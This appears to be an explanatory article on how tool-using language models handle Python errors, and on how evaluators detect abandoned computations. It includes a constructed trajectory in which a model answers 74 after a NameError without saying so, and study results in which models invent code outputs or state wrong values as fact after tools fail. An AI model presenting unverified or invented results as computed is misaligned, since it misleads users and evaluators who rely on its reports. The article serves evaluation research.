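# When a Language Model's Code Fails and It Answers Anyway: Runtime Errors, Abandoned Computations and Repair

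## How a language model computes with Python, and what an error changes

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it does arithmetic the same way, by predicting the next digit. This works for small numbers but goes wrong with large ones. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) measured this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. The accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model, fell from 65.6% to 23.1% when it reasoned in prose. When Codex wrote a Python program and left the calculation to Python, accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 61.2%.

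Developers connect many models to an interpreter, a program that runs the model's Python code and returns whatever the code printed. Solving a problem by alternating written reasoning with such code is called tool-integrated reasoning. When the code fails, the interpreter returns a traceback, a message that identifies the error and the line where it occurred. The model may then fix the code and run it again, or it may abandon the computation and give an answer that no successful run supports. Readers often have no way to tell that the answer lacks this support.

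In the earliest systems, the model could not react to an error in either way. In PAL, the model wrote one program per problem, and Python ran it in "a single, post-hoc, execution" whose result the model never saw. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) used the same design in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, published the same month. If the program crashed, the problem went unsolved. Gao and colleagues noted that one could run the program piece by piece and feed the results back to the model, but they kept to one run for simplicity. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) built that loop in *ToRA*. Their models read the output or the error message, adjusted the code and continued, for at most three runs per problem. Limits have since grown, and *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 128 runs on a single competition problem.

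### The loop, step by step

The full record of one attempt is its trajectory. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, write it as

$$\tau = (q, t_1, c_1, o_1, \dots, t_N, c_N, o_N, a)$$

where $q$ is the problem, $t_i$ the prose the model writes in turn $i$, $c_i$ the code block that follows it, $o_i$ the text the interpreter returns, $N$ the number of turns and $a$ the final answer. The model writes every $t$ and $c$ and the answer. The interpreter supplies every $o$.

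In each turn, the model reads $q$ and everything after it so far, then writes some reasoning followed by some code. The software around the model, usually called the harness, must detect when a code block is complete, pause the model and send the code to the interpreter. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, describe harnesses that wait for a special stop marker after the code. If the model omits the marker, the code may never run. They preferred to trigger the run whenever a well-formed Python block appears. The interpreter then runs the block, the harness appends $o_i$ to the text, and the model continues from the longer text.

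An error changes only the content of $o_i$, which now holds a traceback instead of a number. The model continues from that traceback, and the basic loop doesn't require it to try again. In the algorithm of Gou and colleagues, the attempt ends as soon as the model's latest prose contains a boxed answer, whether or not the last run succeeded. Deployed products also leave the choice to the model. According to Google's documentation for code execution in its Gemini models, after an error the model "may decide to regenerate the code output", up to five times.

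Many attempts that hit an error still end in a correct answer. Bai and colleagues checked 960 responses from a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained, on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high school students. At least one code block failed to run in 39.4% of the correct responses and 64.0% of the wrong ones. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *PruneTIR* that Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had a median of one failed call in correct attempts on the 2024 AIME and four in incorrect ones. Neither comparison shows that errors cause wrong answers, because harder problems produce more of both.

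### What different errors reveal

Failures differ in how much of the block ran before it stopped, and so in what the model can learn from them.

| Failure | How far the code got | What the model can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | Python rejected the block before running a line | The fault lies in how the code is written; the method remains untested |
| Undefined name (NameError) | Up to the line that uses the name | A typo, a skipped step, or a variable that the interpreter no longer holds |
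| Wrong type (TypeError) | Up to an operation that the value does not support | Some intermediate value is not the kind of object the model assumed |
| Missing library | Up to the import | The method may be sound, but it needs other tools here |
| Timeout | Until the harness killed it | The method is too slow, or a loop never ends |
| No output | To the end | Very little: the value may exist, but the code never printed it |

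The last row differs from the others because no traceback appears. A failure is signalled when it produces a traceback or an error status. Empty output is an unsignalled failure, one that looks like success. It arises easily because many harnesses return only what the code prints. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a function's return value reaches the model only if the code prints it.

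Timeouts and missing libraries depend on the host as much as on the code. Google stops a run after 30 seconds and provides a fixed set of libraries that users can't add to. A program that works on a developer's laptop can therefore fail on Google's host even if its logic is correct.

The most common errors depend on the task. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) covers models that write code for SageMath, a mathematics system built on Python. TypeError was the most common error there, with 786 cases, mostly because the models mishandled Sage's own object types. There were also 336 syntax errors, 248 of them from one model, Grok 4.3, which often wrote loops into one-liners joined by semicolons. In *PruneTIR*, NameError and SyntaxError were the two most common errors when Qwen3-8B worked on AIME problems in plain Python.

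NameError is also the most common error in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a study of agents that build financial spreadsheets, with 291 tracebacks against 175 for TypeError. The NameErrors occurred because the agents wrote one long script in chunks, and a later chunk would use a name that an earlier chunk should have defined. In mathematics, a NameError can come from the same habit, but sometimes the earlier block did define the name and the interpreter has since discarded it.

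### Stateful and stateless sandboxes

The interpreter normally runs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that separates the model's code from the rest of the machine. A stateful sandbox keeps variables, imports and functions from one block of code to the next, as a Jupyter notebook does, while a stateless one starts a fresh Python process for every block.

Cheng and colleagues describe the state of a computation as a triple $(x, H, E)$, where $x$ is the problem, $H$ is the text so far, and $E$ is the contents of the sandbox. In a stateful sandbox, $H$ and $E$ grow together, while a stateless one empties $E$ after every block as $H$ keeps growing. The line that defines a variable then remains in $H$ after the process that held the variable has ended, and the next block that uses the name raises a NameError. To carry a value over, the model must print it and copy it into the new code,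 or compute it again.

Hwang and colleagues included a warning in the prompt they used to collect training examples: "Variables do NOT persist between turns." A warning may not be enough for a model trained on examples where variables do persist. May and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples from a stateful sandbox and then ran it in a stateless one, on a task where it had to inspect items with hidden properties and choose a valuable set under a weight limit. Although they stated in the prompt that variables would reset, the model hit a NameError on 3.8 turns per attempt, compared with none when the sandbox matched its training. It also reached 61% of the best possible value instead of 77%, and used 4.4 times as many tokens, largely to rebuild records it had already made.

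The damage was much worse when the harness allowed only 25 tool calls per code block instead of 80. The limit now cut the inspection loop short, the reset erased the partial record, and the model started over. It reached 7% of the best value, compared with 66% in the matched setting. In a follow-up, the researchers let variables survive whenever the limit had interrupted a block. The number of turns with a NameError after an interruption fell from 6.2 per attempt to zero, but this recovered only 17% of the lost quality, and the model restarted its inspections no less often. Telling the model which variables had survived cut the restarts from 86% to 31% of the turns that followed an interruption, but did not change the final quality. This is one artificial task and one small model, so the sizes of these effects will not carry over to other settings. But the results suggest that removing an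 error message does not by itself rescue the computation behind it.

When a block fails halfway, a stateful sandbox can keep the results of the lines that already ran. *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this by running each block statement by statement, so the model can resume from the failing line. On a benchmark of multi-step office and household tasks, GPT 5.4 passed 71.5% with a fresh sandbox for each block and 80.0% with I-PTC, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell slightly, from 84.2% to 82.9%. I-PTC also revises its tool documentation after errors, so any gain is only partly due to persistence.

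Models differ in how much their code relies on variables from earlier runs. Cheng and colleagues gave two open models the same stateful sandbox, which keeps variables between runs. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote short snippets, averaging 137 tokens, that built on earlier variables. MiniMax-M2.7 wrote longer programs, averaging 325 tokens, that defined everything afresh. These programs repeat work unnecessarily in a stateful sandbox, but they would still run in a stateless one, where snippets that rely on earlier variables would fail.

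### A worked example

Problem 3 of the 2026 AIME asks how many integers up to 100 equal $a+b+ab$ for some distinct positive integers $a$ and $b$. Adding 1 makes the expression factor:

$$n + 1 = (a+1)(b+1)$$

Both factors are at least 2, so $n+1$ must be a composite number between 2 and 101. Of the 100 integers in that range, 26 are prime and 74 are composite. The factors must also differ, since $a$ and $b$ do. This rules out the squares of primes, which split only into two equal factors. The squares of primes in the range are 4, 9, 25 and 49, and removing these four from the 74 composites gives the answer, 70.

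The trajectory that follows is constructed for illustration; no model produced it. The sandbox is stateless. The model plans to collect all the values by brute force, and its first block does so correctly:

```python
values = set()
for a in range(1, 100):
    for b in range(a + 1, 101):
        n = a + b + a*b
        if n <= 100:
            values.add(n)
print(sorted(values)[:5])
```

The interpreter returns `[5, 7, 9, 11, 13]`. The model finds this plausible and asks for the count in a second block, which consists of `print(len(values))`. A new process runs it, and the output is a traceback:

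```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "main.py", line 1, in <module>
NameError: name 'values' is not defined
```

The model then uses algebra to find the factorisation and derive that $n+1$ must be composite. It subtracts the 26 primes from the 100 integers and answers 74.

Every step of that arithmetic is right. What went missing is the condition that $a$ and $b$ differ. The code had enforced it, in the `a + 1` where the inner loop starts, and when the model left the code behind it left the condition behind as well. The repair takes one line, placed above the line that failed:

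```python
values = {a + b + a*b for a in range(1, 100) for b in range(a + 1, 101) if a + b + a*b <= 100}
print(len(values))
```

This prints 70.

Hwang and colleagues show a real attempt at the same problem by their model, ThinC-4B. Its first block printed the count, 70, and four more blocks checked it. As printed, the third block uses a set built in the second, and it ran without an error. The same kind of reuse fails in the constructed case, so whether it works depends on the sandbox.

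### What a model can do after an error

After the NameError, the model in the example could continue in several ways. It could repair the block, as above. It could rewrite the method, for example by testing for each $n$ whether $n+1$ has two unequal factors greater than 1, which uses nothing from the lost block. It could count by hand and either say so or present 74 as if the program had computed it. It could invent an output by writing that the code printed 74. Or it could make an honest failure report, saying that the computation failed and there is no verified result.

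Zhang and colleagues give an example of a model openly giving up on a computation. Qwen3-8B was counting the intersections of two graphs when it hit a syntax error and then a ValueError. It wrote that it would assume 16 "based on the symmetry and periodicity of the functions", and added that it was not entirely sure. The correct count was 385. The model admitted its guess only in the prose before the boxed answer, so an application that extracts only the boxed number would pass on 16 without the warning. In another of their examples, the model got a NameError for the variable `d` and kept trying, without progress, until it ran out of turns and gave no answer.

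A language model can write both a program and its supposed output. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model only on examples that used the sandbox, then tested it with the sandbox removed. The model wrote programs in its prose, made up their results and reasoned from them. Its accuracy without tools on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard problems, fell from 54.3% before the fine-tuning to 34.1% after it. No error prompted the made-up results, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a traceback leads to fabrication.

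An aborted run is a single execution that an error stopped before it produced its result. A computation is abandoned if its run was aborted and it never ran successfully before the model answered. An aborted run can be identified as soon as $o_i$ comes back, but abandonment can only be judged after the model answers. The constructed trajectory contains one aborted run and one abandoned computation. With the repair added, it would still contain the aborted run but no abandoned computation. A run that uses a rewritten method also counts as successful if its output supplies the quantity the failed block was meant to find.

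Counting errors or finished tasks therefore doesn't show how many computations a model abandoned. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, 547 test cells contained at least one visible Python failure, and in 539 of them the agent still delivered a workbook. We can't tell from this how many of those agents fixed the code and how many worked around it. A correct answer isn't evidence enough that the code was fixed, either. If the model in the example had remembered the four squares of primes, it would have answered 70 correctly despite abandoning the computation.

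## Recognising an abandoned computation and counting how often it happens

To learn whether a model abandoned a computation, someone has to check the transcript, or write a program that does. Four steps settle most cases:

1. Find the last run that failed.
2. See whether the same computation ran successfully later.
3. See whether the final value appears in any output.
4. See whether the answer discloses the failure.

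In the constructed AIME trajectory, the last run that failed was `print(len(values))`, and no later block counted the values. The model answered 74, which doesn't appear in the only output, `[5, 7, 9, 11, 13]`, and its answer doesn't mention the NameError. So the model abandoned the computation without disclosing it. Each of these checks can mislead in real transcripts, which are messier.

Transcripts without any code need a separate category. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-Thinking a Python tool on the BeyondAIME problems, and it averaged 0.00 calls per attempt, while the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 0.07. A model that runs no code has no computation to abandon, so including these attempts in the total would understate the abandonment rate.

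Code that never reaches the interpreter is also easy to miss. Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, had five models write Python for school algebra problems. They distinguished three kinds of failure: code that broke the required output format, code that crashed or timed out, and code that ran but computed the wrong value. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures were format violations, which a search for tracebacks would not find.

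### Finding the failed run

Searching the outputs for words such as "error" or "failed" can miscount failures. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email tasks, corrects an earlier analysis that treated an empty list of failures as an error and so concluded that every batch move by Anthropic's Sonnet had failed. The benchmark also cuts tool results off at 8,000 characters. A list cut off partway can't be parsed, and a script that doesn't check for truncation would count it as another failure.

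Having the harness record the status of each run as it happens is safer. The sandbox in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* distinguishes an exception in the model's code, a timeout, a crash of the process, and a fault in the hosting container, which the model didn't cause. A reader still has to identify failures that give no signal, such as empty output.

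Checking only the last failed run may also miss an abandoned computation. Suppose a model's enumeration times out and the model estimates the count by hand. It then makes a typo in a short block that formats the answer, and fixes it at once. The last failure was repaired, but the model never completed the enumeration that should have produced the answer. The checks therefore have to cover earlier failures too.

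In the reverse case, a model computes the answer, then writes a second program to confirm it, and that program crashes. The earlier run still supports the answer, but anyone who looks only at what came after the crash would wrongly call this an abandoned computation.

### Following the computation

It helps to write down what the failed block was supposed to produce, such as "the number of distinct values", before checking whether the same computation ran later. Otherwise any successful run can look like a repair. A model can make a block run by deleting the line that failed, so that the block no longer computes the quantity. *EmailBench* reports how often the next call after a failure succeeds, but notes that this doesn't establish that the model recovered the original task.

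*SecondChance* (2026) measures this difference. It starts agents from a point in a task where an error has already occurred, then records separately whether they correct the error and whether they complete the recovery. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, 40 of the 84 continuations that succeeded at the task left the original error in place. On customer-service tasks, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors when given a repair plan but completed no recoveries. These were errors in an agent's actions, and the proportions may be quite different for tracebacks. But they show that we can't tell what happened to a computation just from whether the task was finished or a step was corrected, so we have to read the computation itself.

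### Tracing the final value

The easiest check to automate is whether the final value appears in the outputs, but coincidences can easily make it give the wrong result. Suppose the first block in the constructed example had printed all the values it found, not only the first five. The list would include 74, since $2 + 24 + 2 \cdot 24 = 74$, so the model's wrong answer would pass the check even though the program never produced it as a count. The right answer, 70, would not be in the list because 71 is prime, so a model that had counted correctly by hand would fail the check.

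A hand-computed value can also appear in the output because the model put it there. Cheng and colleagues show Qwen3-30B-Thinking working through a counting problem in prose and getting 75.625, although the answer had to be a whole number. It then made its only call to Python, with the same flawed assumptions written into the code as constants. Rounding down hid the inconsistency, and the model answered 75 when the correct answer was 88.

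Matching can also be too strict. A program may print 0.5 where the answer is written 1/2. Many AIME problems ask for $m+n$, where $m/n$ is a fraction in lowest terms. A model may read the fraction from the output and add the two numbers itself, giving an answer that no program printed. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* reports a similar problem in comparing answers with a reference. Its symbolic checker did not accept 60.8% of the answers. A panel of three judge models then overturned 30.8% of those rejections, mostly because the answer was equivalent but in a different form.

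When a model's written reasoning and its code give different results, the transcript can show which one the model followed. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) uses a judge prompt to label whether the model trusted its reasoning, trusted the code's result, or faced no such conflict. This method doesn't show which one the model followed when both give the same number.

### Checking for disclosure

A disclosure only counts if the user sees it. The user may not see an admission in the prose, like Qwen3-8B's about the 16 intersections, so the whole response and the extracted answer are worth labelling separately.

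A judge model can help detect abandoned computations. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses one to label factual claims as grounded or ungrounded in the tool outputs. Its rubric counts a report that a tool returned an error as grounded, so an honest failure report isn't penalised. Domain knowledge counts as neither, so it is unclear how to classify a number that the evaluated model worked out without running code.

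The system prompt can affect the label too. The one in *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) instructs the model to "fall back to simulating the calculation yourself" if a tool keeps failing. A model that does so is abandoning the computation on instruction. The prompt also allows, but doesn't require, the model to say "Tool verification failed, but based on logical reasoning, the answer is..." This wording describes the failed run as a verification even if the run was meant to produce the answer.

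Some computations can't be repaired. In one arm of the coding tests in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a data service refused access. The agents reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a result file. That was the right outcome, so a count of faults shouldn't include these runs.

With these complications in mind, the checks combine as follows.

| Did the same computation run? | Is the final value in an output? | Does the answer disclose the failure? | Label |
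|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | Completed despite an error |
| Yes | No | Either | Completed, but the answer may have another source; read by hand |
| No | Yes | Either | Abandoned, with a possible coincidence or copied value; read by hand |
| No | No | Yes | Abandoned and disclosed |
| No | No | No | Abandoned and undisclosed |

Reading every transcript is slow, so evaluators often hand part of the work to a model. For *Claw-Eval* (2026), researchers read 100 failed agent trajectories, agreed on eight failure modes, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro assign one mode to each of 648 cases in which a model had failed the same task three times. The mode "hit a tool error and never got past it" accounted for 8.2%, or about 53 cases. This isn't an abandonment rate, because a case with a tool error could be labelled with another cause instead, and the sample leaves out every abandoned computation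 that still ended in success.

### A count from 960 responses

The 960 AIME responses that Bai and colleagues checked allow a rough count for one small model, which answered 60 problems 16 times each. Of these responses, 345 were correct. According to the published table, every code block ran in 60.6% of the correct responses and 36.0% of the wrong ones. The last block ran in 65.5% of the correct responses and 40.2% of the wrong ones.

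The counts below are calculated from those percentages and don't appear in the paper. Among the correct responses, the last block ran in about 226, and every block ran in about 209. The difference is about 17 responses that had an error in an earlier block but ended with code that worked. The same subtraction for the wrong responses gives $247 - 221 = 26$.

| What happened to the code | Responses | Correct | Accuracy |
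|---|---|---|---|
| Every block ran | 430 | 209 | 49% |
| At least one block failed, but the last one ran | 43 | 17 | 40% |
| The last block failed | 487 | 119 | 24% |
| All responses | 960 | 345 | 36% |

About 530 responses contained an error, and 43 of them (8%) ended with code that ran. The remaining 487 make up half of all responses.

The table only covers the status of the last block, so we can't conclude from it that the model abandoned 92% of the computations that hit an error. That figure could be too high, because in some of the 487 responses an earlier block may have produced the answer before a later check crashed. It could also be too low, because some of the 43 may have ended with a successful run of something else.

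Responses without code are another complication, though probably a small one, since Bai and colleagues report that nearly all responses contained code by the end of training. If they counted a response without code as one where every block ran, but not as one where the last block ran, more than 43 responses would have returned to working code. Twenty responses without code would raise the figure from 8% to 12%.

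A tight limit on code runs could also explain some of the failures, because a model that has used up its runs can't try again. During training, the limit rose from two runs per response to four. Correct responses contained 1.47 blocks on average and wrong ones 2.11. If the limit was also four in the test, and every response contained at least one block, those averages mean that at most about 280 responses used all four runs. At least 200 or so of the 487 must then have ended on a failed block with runs left, so the limit can't explain them.

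When the last code block ran, 226 of 473 answers were correct (48%), compared with 119 of 487 (24%) when it failed. Harder problems could explain the whole gap, so these figures don't show whether abandoning the code lowered the model's accuracy.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose half the problems are easy, with 60% accuracy and a failed last block in 20% of responses, and the other half are hard, with 12% accuracy and a failed last block in 80%. Suppose also that within each half, a failure makes no difference to the answer. Overall accuracy is then 36%, as in the real data. Accuracy is 50% when the last block runs and 22% when it fails, a slightly wider gap than the one observed.

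Comparing responses to the same problem would remove most of this confound, and 16 samples per problem would make that possible, but the published table pools all 60 problems. The comparison between the 43 responses that returned to working code and the 487 that didn't has the same weakness, and the group of 43 is small. Even if those 43 were independent, a 95% interval for their 40% accuracy would run from about 26% to 54%.

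Bai and colleagues suggest that errors can help because a traceback forces the model to reflect and revise, and they cite the correct responses that contained failing code. But by the calculation above, 119 of those 136 responses ended on a block that failed. Successful revision of the code can explain few of these correct answers, unless a working run came before the final failure. The model may instead have learned something from the traceback and finished by hand, or it may already have known the answer.

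### Recovery@k

Hwang and colleagues measured what happens when an attempt starts badly. Their measure, Recovery@k, takes the trajectories whose first $k$ code blocks all raise an error and gives the share that still reach the correct answer:

$$\text{Recovery@}k = \frac{\text{trajectories whose first } k \text{ blocks fail and whose answer is correct}}{\text{trajectories whose first } k \text{ blocks fail}}$$

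They calculated it for several models on five sets of competition problems, with $k$ from 1 to 5. ThinC-4B, which they trained to reason almost entirely in code, scored between 64% and 69% for $k$ = 1, 2 and 3, then fell to 54.5% at $k$ = 4 and 33.3% at $k$ = 5. ASTER-4B, which alternates prose and code and starts from the same base model, fell from 52.1% at $k$ = 1 to 18.5% at $k$ = 5. The larger rStar2-Agent-14B fell from 39.1% to zero.

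ThinC-4B was also the most accurate of the three overall, so errors don't explain all of its lead. Its average accuracy on the five problem sets was 78.1%, compared with 73.8% for ASTER-4B and 61.5% for rStar2-Agent-14B. After one failed block, ThinC-4B scored 9 to 14 points below its average, while the other two models, which mix prose and code, each scored about 22 points below theirs. This comparison is rough, because the averages give each problem set equal weight and Recovery@k may not.

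Recovery@k requires only a correct answer, although its name suggests that the model recovered its code. A model that gives up on Python after one traceback counts as having recovered if it then solves the problem by hand or guesses correctly. The measure therefore can't distinguish a repair from an abandoned computation followed by a correct answer.

The measure also covers different problems for each model. A stronger model's first code block might fail only on the hardest problems, while a weaker model's also fails on easy ones, which would give the weaker model an easier set to recover on. A fair comparison would use the same problems for every model and cause the same failure in each attempt.

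Higher values of $k$ introduce a further selection effect. A model that answers straight after its first error never writes a second block, so the attempt counts towards Recovery@1 but not towards Recovery@2 or beyond. The later figures therefore leave out the quickest cases of giving up.

The significance of five failures also depends on how many calls a model usually makes. Five failed calls make up most of a typical attempt by ThinC-4B, which averaged 6.1 calls per attempt, but less than half of one by ASTER-4B, which averaged 11.1. ThinC-4B's percentages at $k$ = 4 and 5 may also be based on few trajectories, so they deserve less weight than those at smaller $k$.

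Recovery@k also misses errors that come later. In the constructed example, the first block ran and the second one failed, so the attempt wouldn't appear in Recovery@1.

### The code-grounded answer rate

Hwang and colleagues also measured how often the final answer appeared in the output of at least one code block. It did so in 99.2% of ThinC-4B's trajectories, 88.4% of ReTool-32B's and 74.3% of rStar2-Agent-14B's. Several other models had lower rates.

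This applies the value check to every trajectory, whether or not any code failed. It is useful as a warning sign, since about a quarter of rStar2-Agent-14B's answers never appeared in any code output. But the model may have reached many of those answers by reasoning, without hitting an error, so that fraction doesn't estimate how often it abandoned a computation.

A high rate of code-grounded answers doesn't make a model accurate either, because code can run and still produce a wrong answer. ReTool-32B had more code-grounded answers than rStar2-Agent-14B but a lower average accuracy, 50.7% compared with 61.5%.

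ThinC-4B's 99.2% partly reflects its format. The model writes no prose between code blocks, so it has little room to work out an answer outside the code. It also wrote 349 lines of code per attempt, compared with 102 for ASTER-4B. More code probably prints more numbers, which makes a coincidental match more likely. The true rate is likely still high, but the figure may not be accurate to within a percentage point or two.

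The two measures are more useful together to someone building a system. Among trajectories with a failed block, one could count the code-grounded correct answers separately from the ungrounded ones, which Recovery@k counts as recoveries even though no output contains them. Hwang and colleagues report the two measures separately, so their figures don't give this split.

### Larger and proprietary models

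These counts come from models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Several 2026 studies cover larger and proprietary models, but none isolates interpreter errors and checks, for each one, whether the computation ever ran before the model gave its final answer.

*Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* comes closest to measuring how often models abandon computations. It tested 15 systems on 133 research-level problems and counted timeouts and crashes as failures, as well as exceptions. After a failed call, the next call succeeded 77% of the time for GPT-5.5 but only 16% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's rate was low largely because 41% of its calls timed out and it kept retrying variants of the same infeasible computation instead of abandoning it.

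In at least one comparison, success on the next call was also little related to the final result. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded on 71% of its next calls and solved 66.9% of the problems, the same share as Sonnet 5.

Next-call figures can also leave out abandoned computations, because a model that answers straight after a failed call makes no next call to count. *EmailBench* excludes such failures from its next-call figures. A model could therefore give up often and still have a high next-call success rate.

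The SageMath experiment also shows why a labeller should record whether the model or the call limit ended an attempt. Each model could make at most 15 tool calls before it had to answer. GPT-5.5 finished on its own in 91% of its runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 did so in only 35%. An answer is equally unsupported whether the model abandoned the computation or ran out of calls, but the two cases need different fixes.

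Studies of office and coding agents report fairly high recovery rates, but for a mixture of errors:

- *LH-Bench* (2026) followed Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI as they turned designs into web code. They corrected 70.3% of 590 errors. The rate was above 85% for syntax, type and build errors, but most of the errors were tool-call failures, which included missing files and denied permissions.
- *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that a recovery followed 89.8% of the tool errors in its general sample. Of 1,400 runs with full marks, 403 contained an error.
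- *BankerToolBench* (2026) counted tracebacks together with failed commands and unsuccessful responses from other tools. Errors made up between 2.3% of calls for GPT-5.4 and 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents recovered from most of them within the same run.

These rates probably don't carry over to mathematics. A coding agent usually can't pass without delivering a working program. In mathematics, the grader often checks only a number, which the model can produce without working code.

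*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. While recovery was still possible, 92% of successful runs responded to an error signal, compared with 37% of failed runs. When a recovery attempt failed, the agent gave up immediately in only 18% of cases and otherwise carried on without making progress. Someone looking for abandonment only in short transcripts would therefore miss most of these failures.

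The best models also produce few cases to study. In the SageMath experiment, Claude Opus 4.7's code raised 31 exceptions across all 133 problems. If the model had abandoned about half of those computations, the estimated rate of abandonment would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, even if every one were labelled.

Researchers can get more cases by causing failures deliberately. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) made actions fail at random 15% of the time, then checked whether the agent ever repeated the failed action. GPT-5.4 repeated 58.6% of failed actions and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated 59.4%. This resembles the check for whether the same computation ran later. But the failures were tool timeouts, which a plain retry can fix, while a NameError will return until the model changes the code. An agent may also have had good reason not to repeat an action, such as having found the same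 information another way.

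## What the model tells the user after a tool fails

Whether a model repairs its code doesn't determine what it tells the user. An unverified answer does more harm when the model presents it as verified. In the constructed example, the model gets a NameError and answers 74. If it adds that its program failed and that it counted by hand without checking the result, the answer is still wrong, but the user knows to check it. If it instead writes that it counted the values with a program, the user has a reason to trust the number and probably won't check it.

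Benchmarks that score only the final answer give zero to both replies and to an honest failure report. Two studies from late 2026 grade what the model tells the user. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) gave models a tool that never returned the value they needed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) made tools fail partway through longer tasks. Both studies cover tools in general rather than Python errors.

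### Faults in the middle of a task

Kaynar and colleagues gave agents eight tools, including file access, a database, a local web server and a shell that could run Python. They wrote 30 tasks, each with a known answer and more than one way to reach it, and made one chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, a retry had a 50% chance of working. The other six faults persisted no matter how many times the agent retried.

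Four models attempted the tasks: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, the reasoning model DeepSeek-V4, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each made 525 runs with a planned fault, for a total of 2,100. That total includes 118 runs in which the agent never made the call that would have failed.

A judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known answer. It labelled an answer "correct" if the two matched, even if the agent had used a workaround; "fabricated" if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value; and "honest failure" if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

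"Fabricated" usually means stating as fact a value that no tool output supports. Here it also covers totals that the agent added up correctly from incomplete data, and ordinary mistakes that the model might have made with working tools. Likewise, "honest failure" includes runs that ended without any answer.

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, as a share of runs without a correct answer |
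|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 32% |

The last column is calculated from the others and doesn't appear in the paper. It shows how models report failures, separately from how often they repair them. Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek, but when it didn't recover, it presented a wrong answer as fact about half the time, compared with one time in six for DeepSeek. Llama-3.1-8B recovered least often, but it fabricated answers in a smaller share of its failures than Haiku did. Some of its "honest" failures may be runs that produced no answer.

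The results also vary by fault.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, as a share of runs without a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 63% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 37% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 16% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 37% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% | 33% |
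| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 20% |
| Non-zero exit | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% | 27% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 14% |

Non-zero exit is the closest of these faults to a traceback, because a Python script that stops on an uncaught exception returns exit code 1. When the agents didn't recover from it, they asserted something wrong about a quarter of the time. But the comparison with failed code is loose, because this fault persisted on every retry and the agent had to find another route, while a one-line edit can fix a NameError. The sample may also be small, since the three percentages match five ninths, one ninth and three ninths, which would fit as few as 36 runs.

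Partial data led to by far the most fabrication, at 38.3% of runs. In one run, a file read returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. The 38.3% rate is probably too low for data that really is incomplete. The fault took effect in 307 of 324 runs, but in 84 of the 307 it changed nothing, for example because the output had only one row. If every fabricated answer came from the remaining 223 runs, the rate in those runs was 56%.

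Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model, but this holds mainly because of one fault, partial data. Fabrication rates for the other eight faults range from 6% to 16%, a narrower spread than the 5.5% to 25.9% between models. By their calculation, fault type explains about 6% of the variance in fabrication and the model about 4%, so most of the variance depends on something else.

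The high rate of honest failure after a denied permission also depends on the harness, which stopped agents from changing file permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that block, DeepSeek's share of correct answers on this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues say the main cause of fabrication is "silent ingestion," in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first sees it, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on it. The same could happen in the constructed example, where the first block prints only the first five values. A model that mistook these for the complete list would answer 5, and no traceback would show the mistake.

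Several failed retries might instead lead an agent to invent an answer. To test this, Kaynar and colleagues counted how often the agent retried the same visibly failing call in the runs with persistent faults.

| Retries | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 20.7% | 45.1% | 34.3% | 1,322 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 19.0% | 69.0% | 84 |
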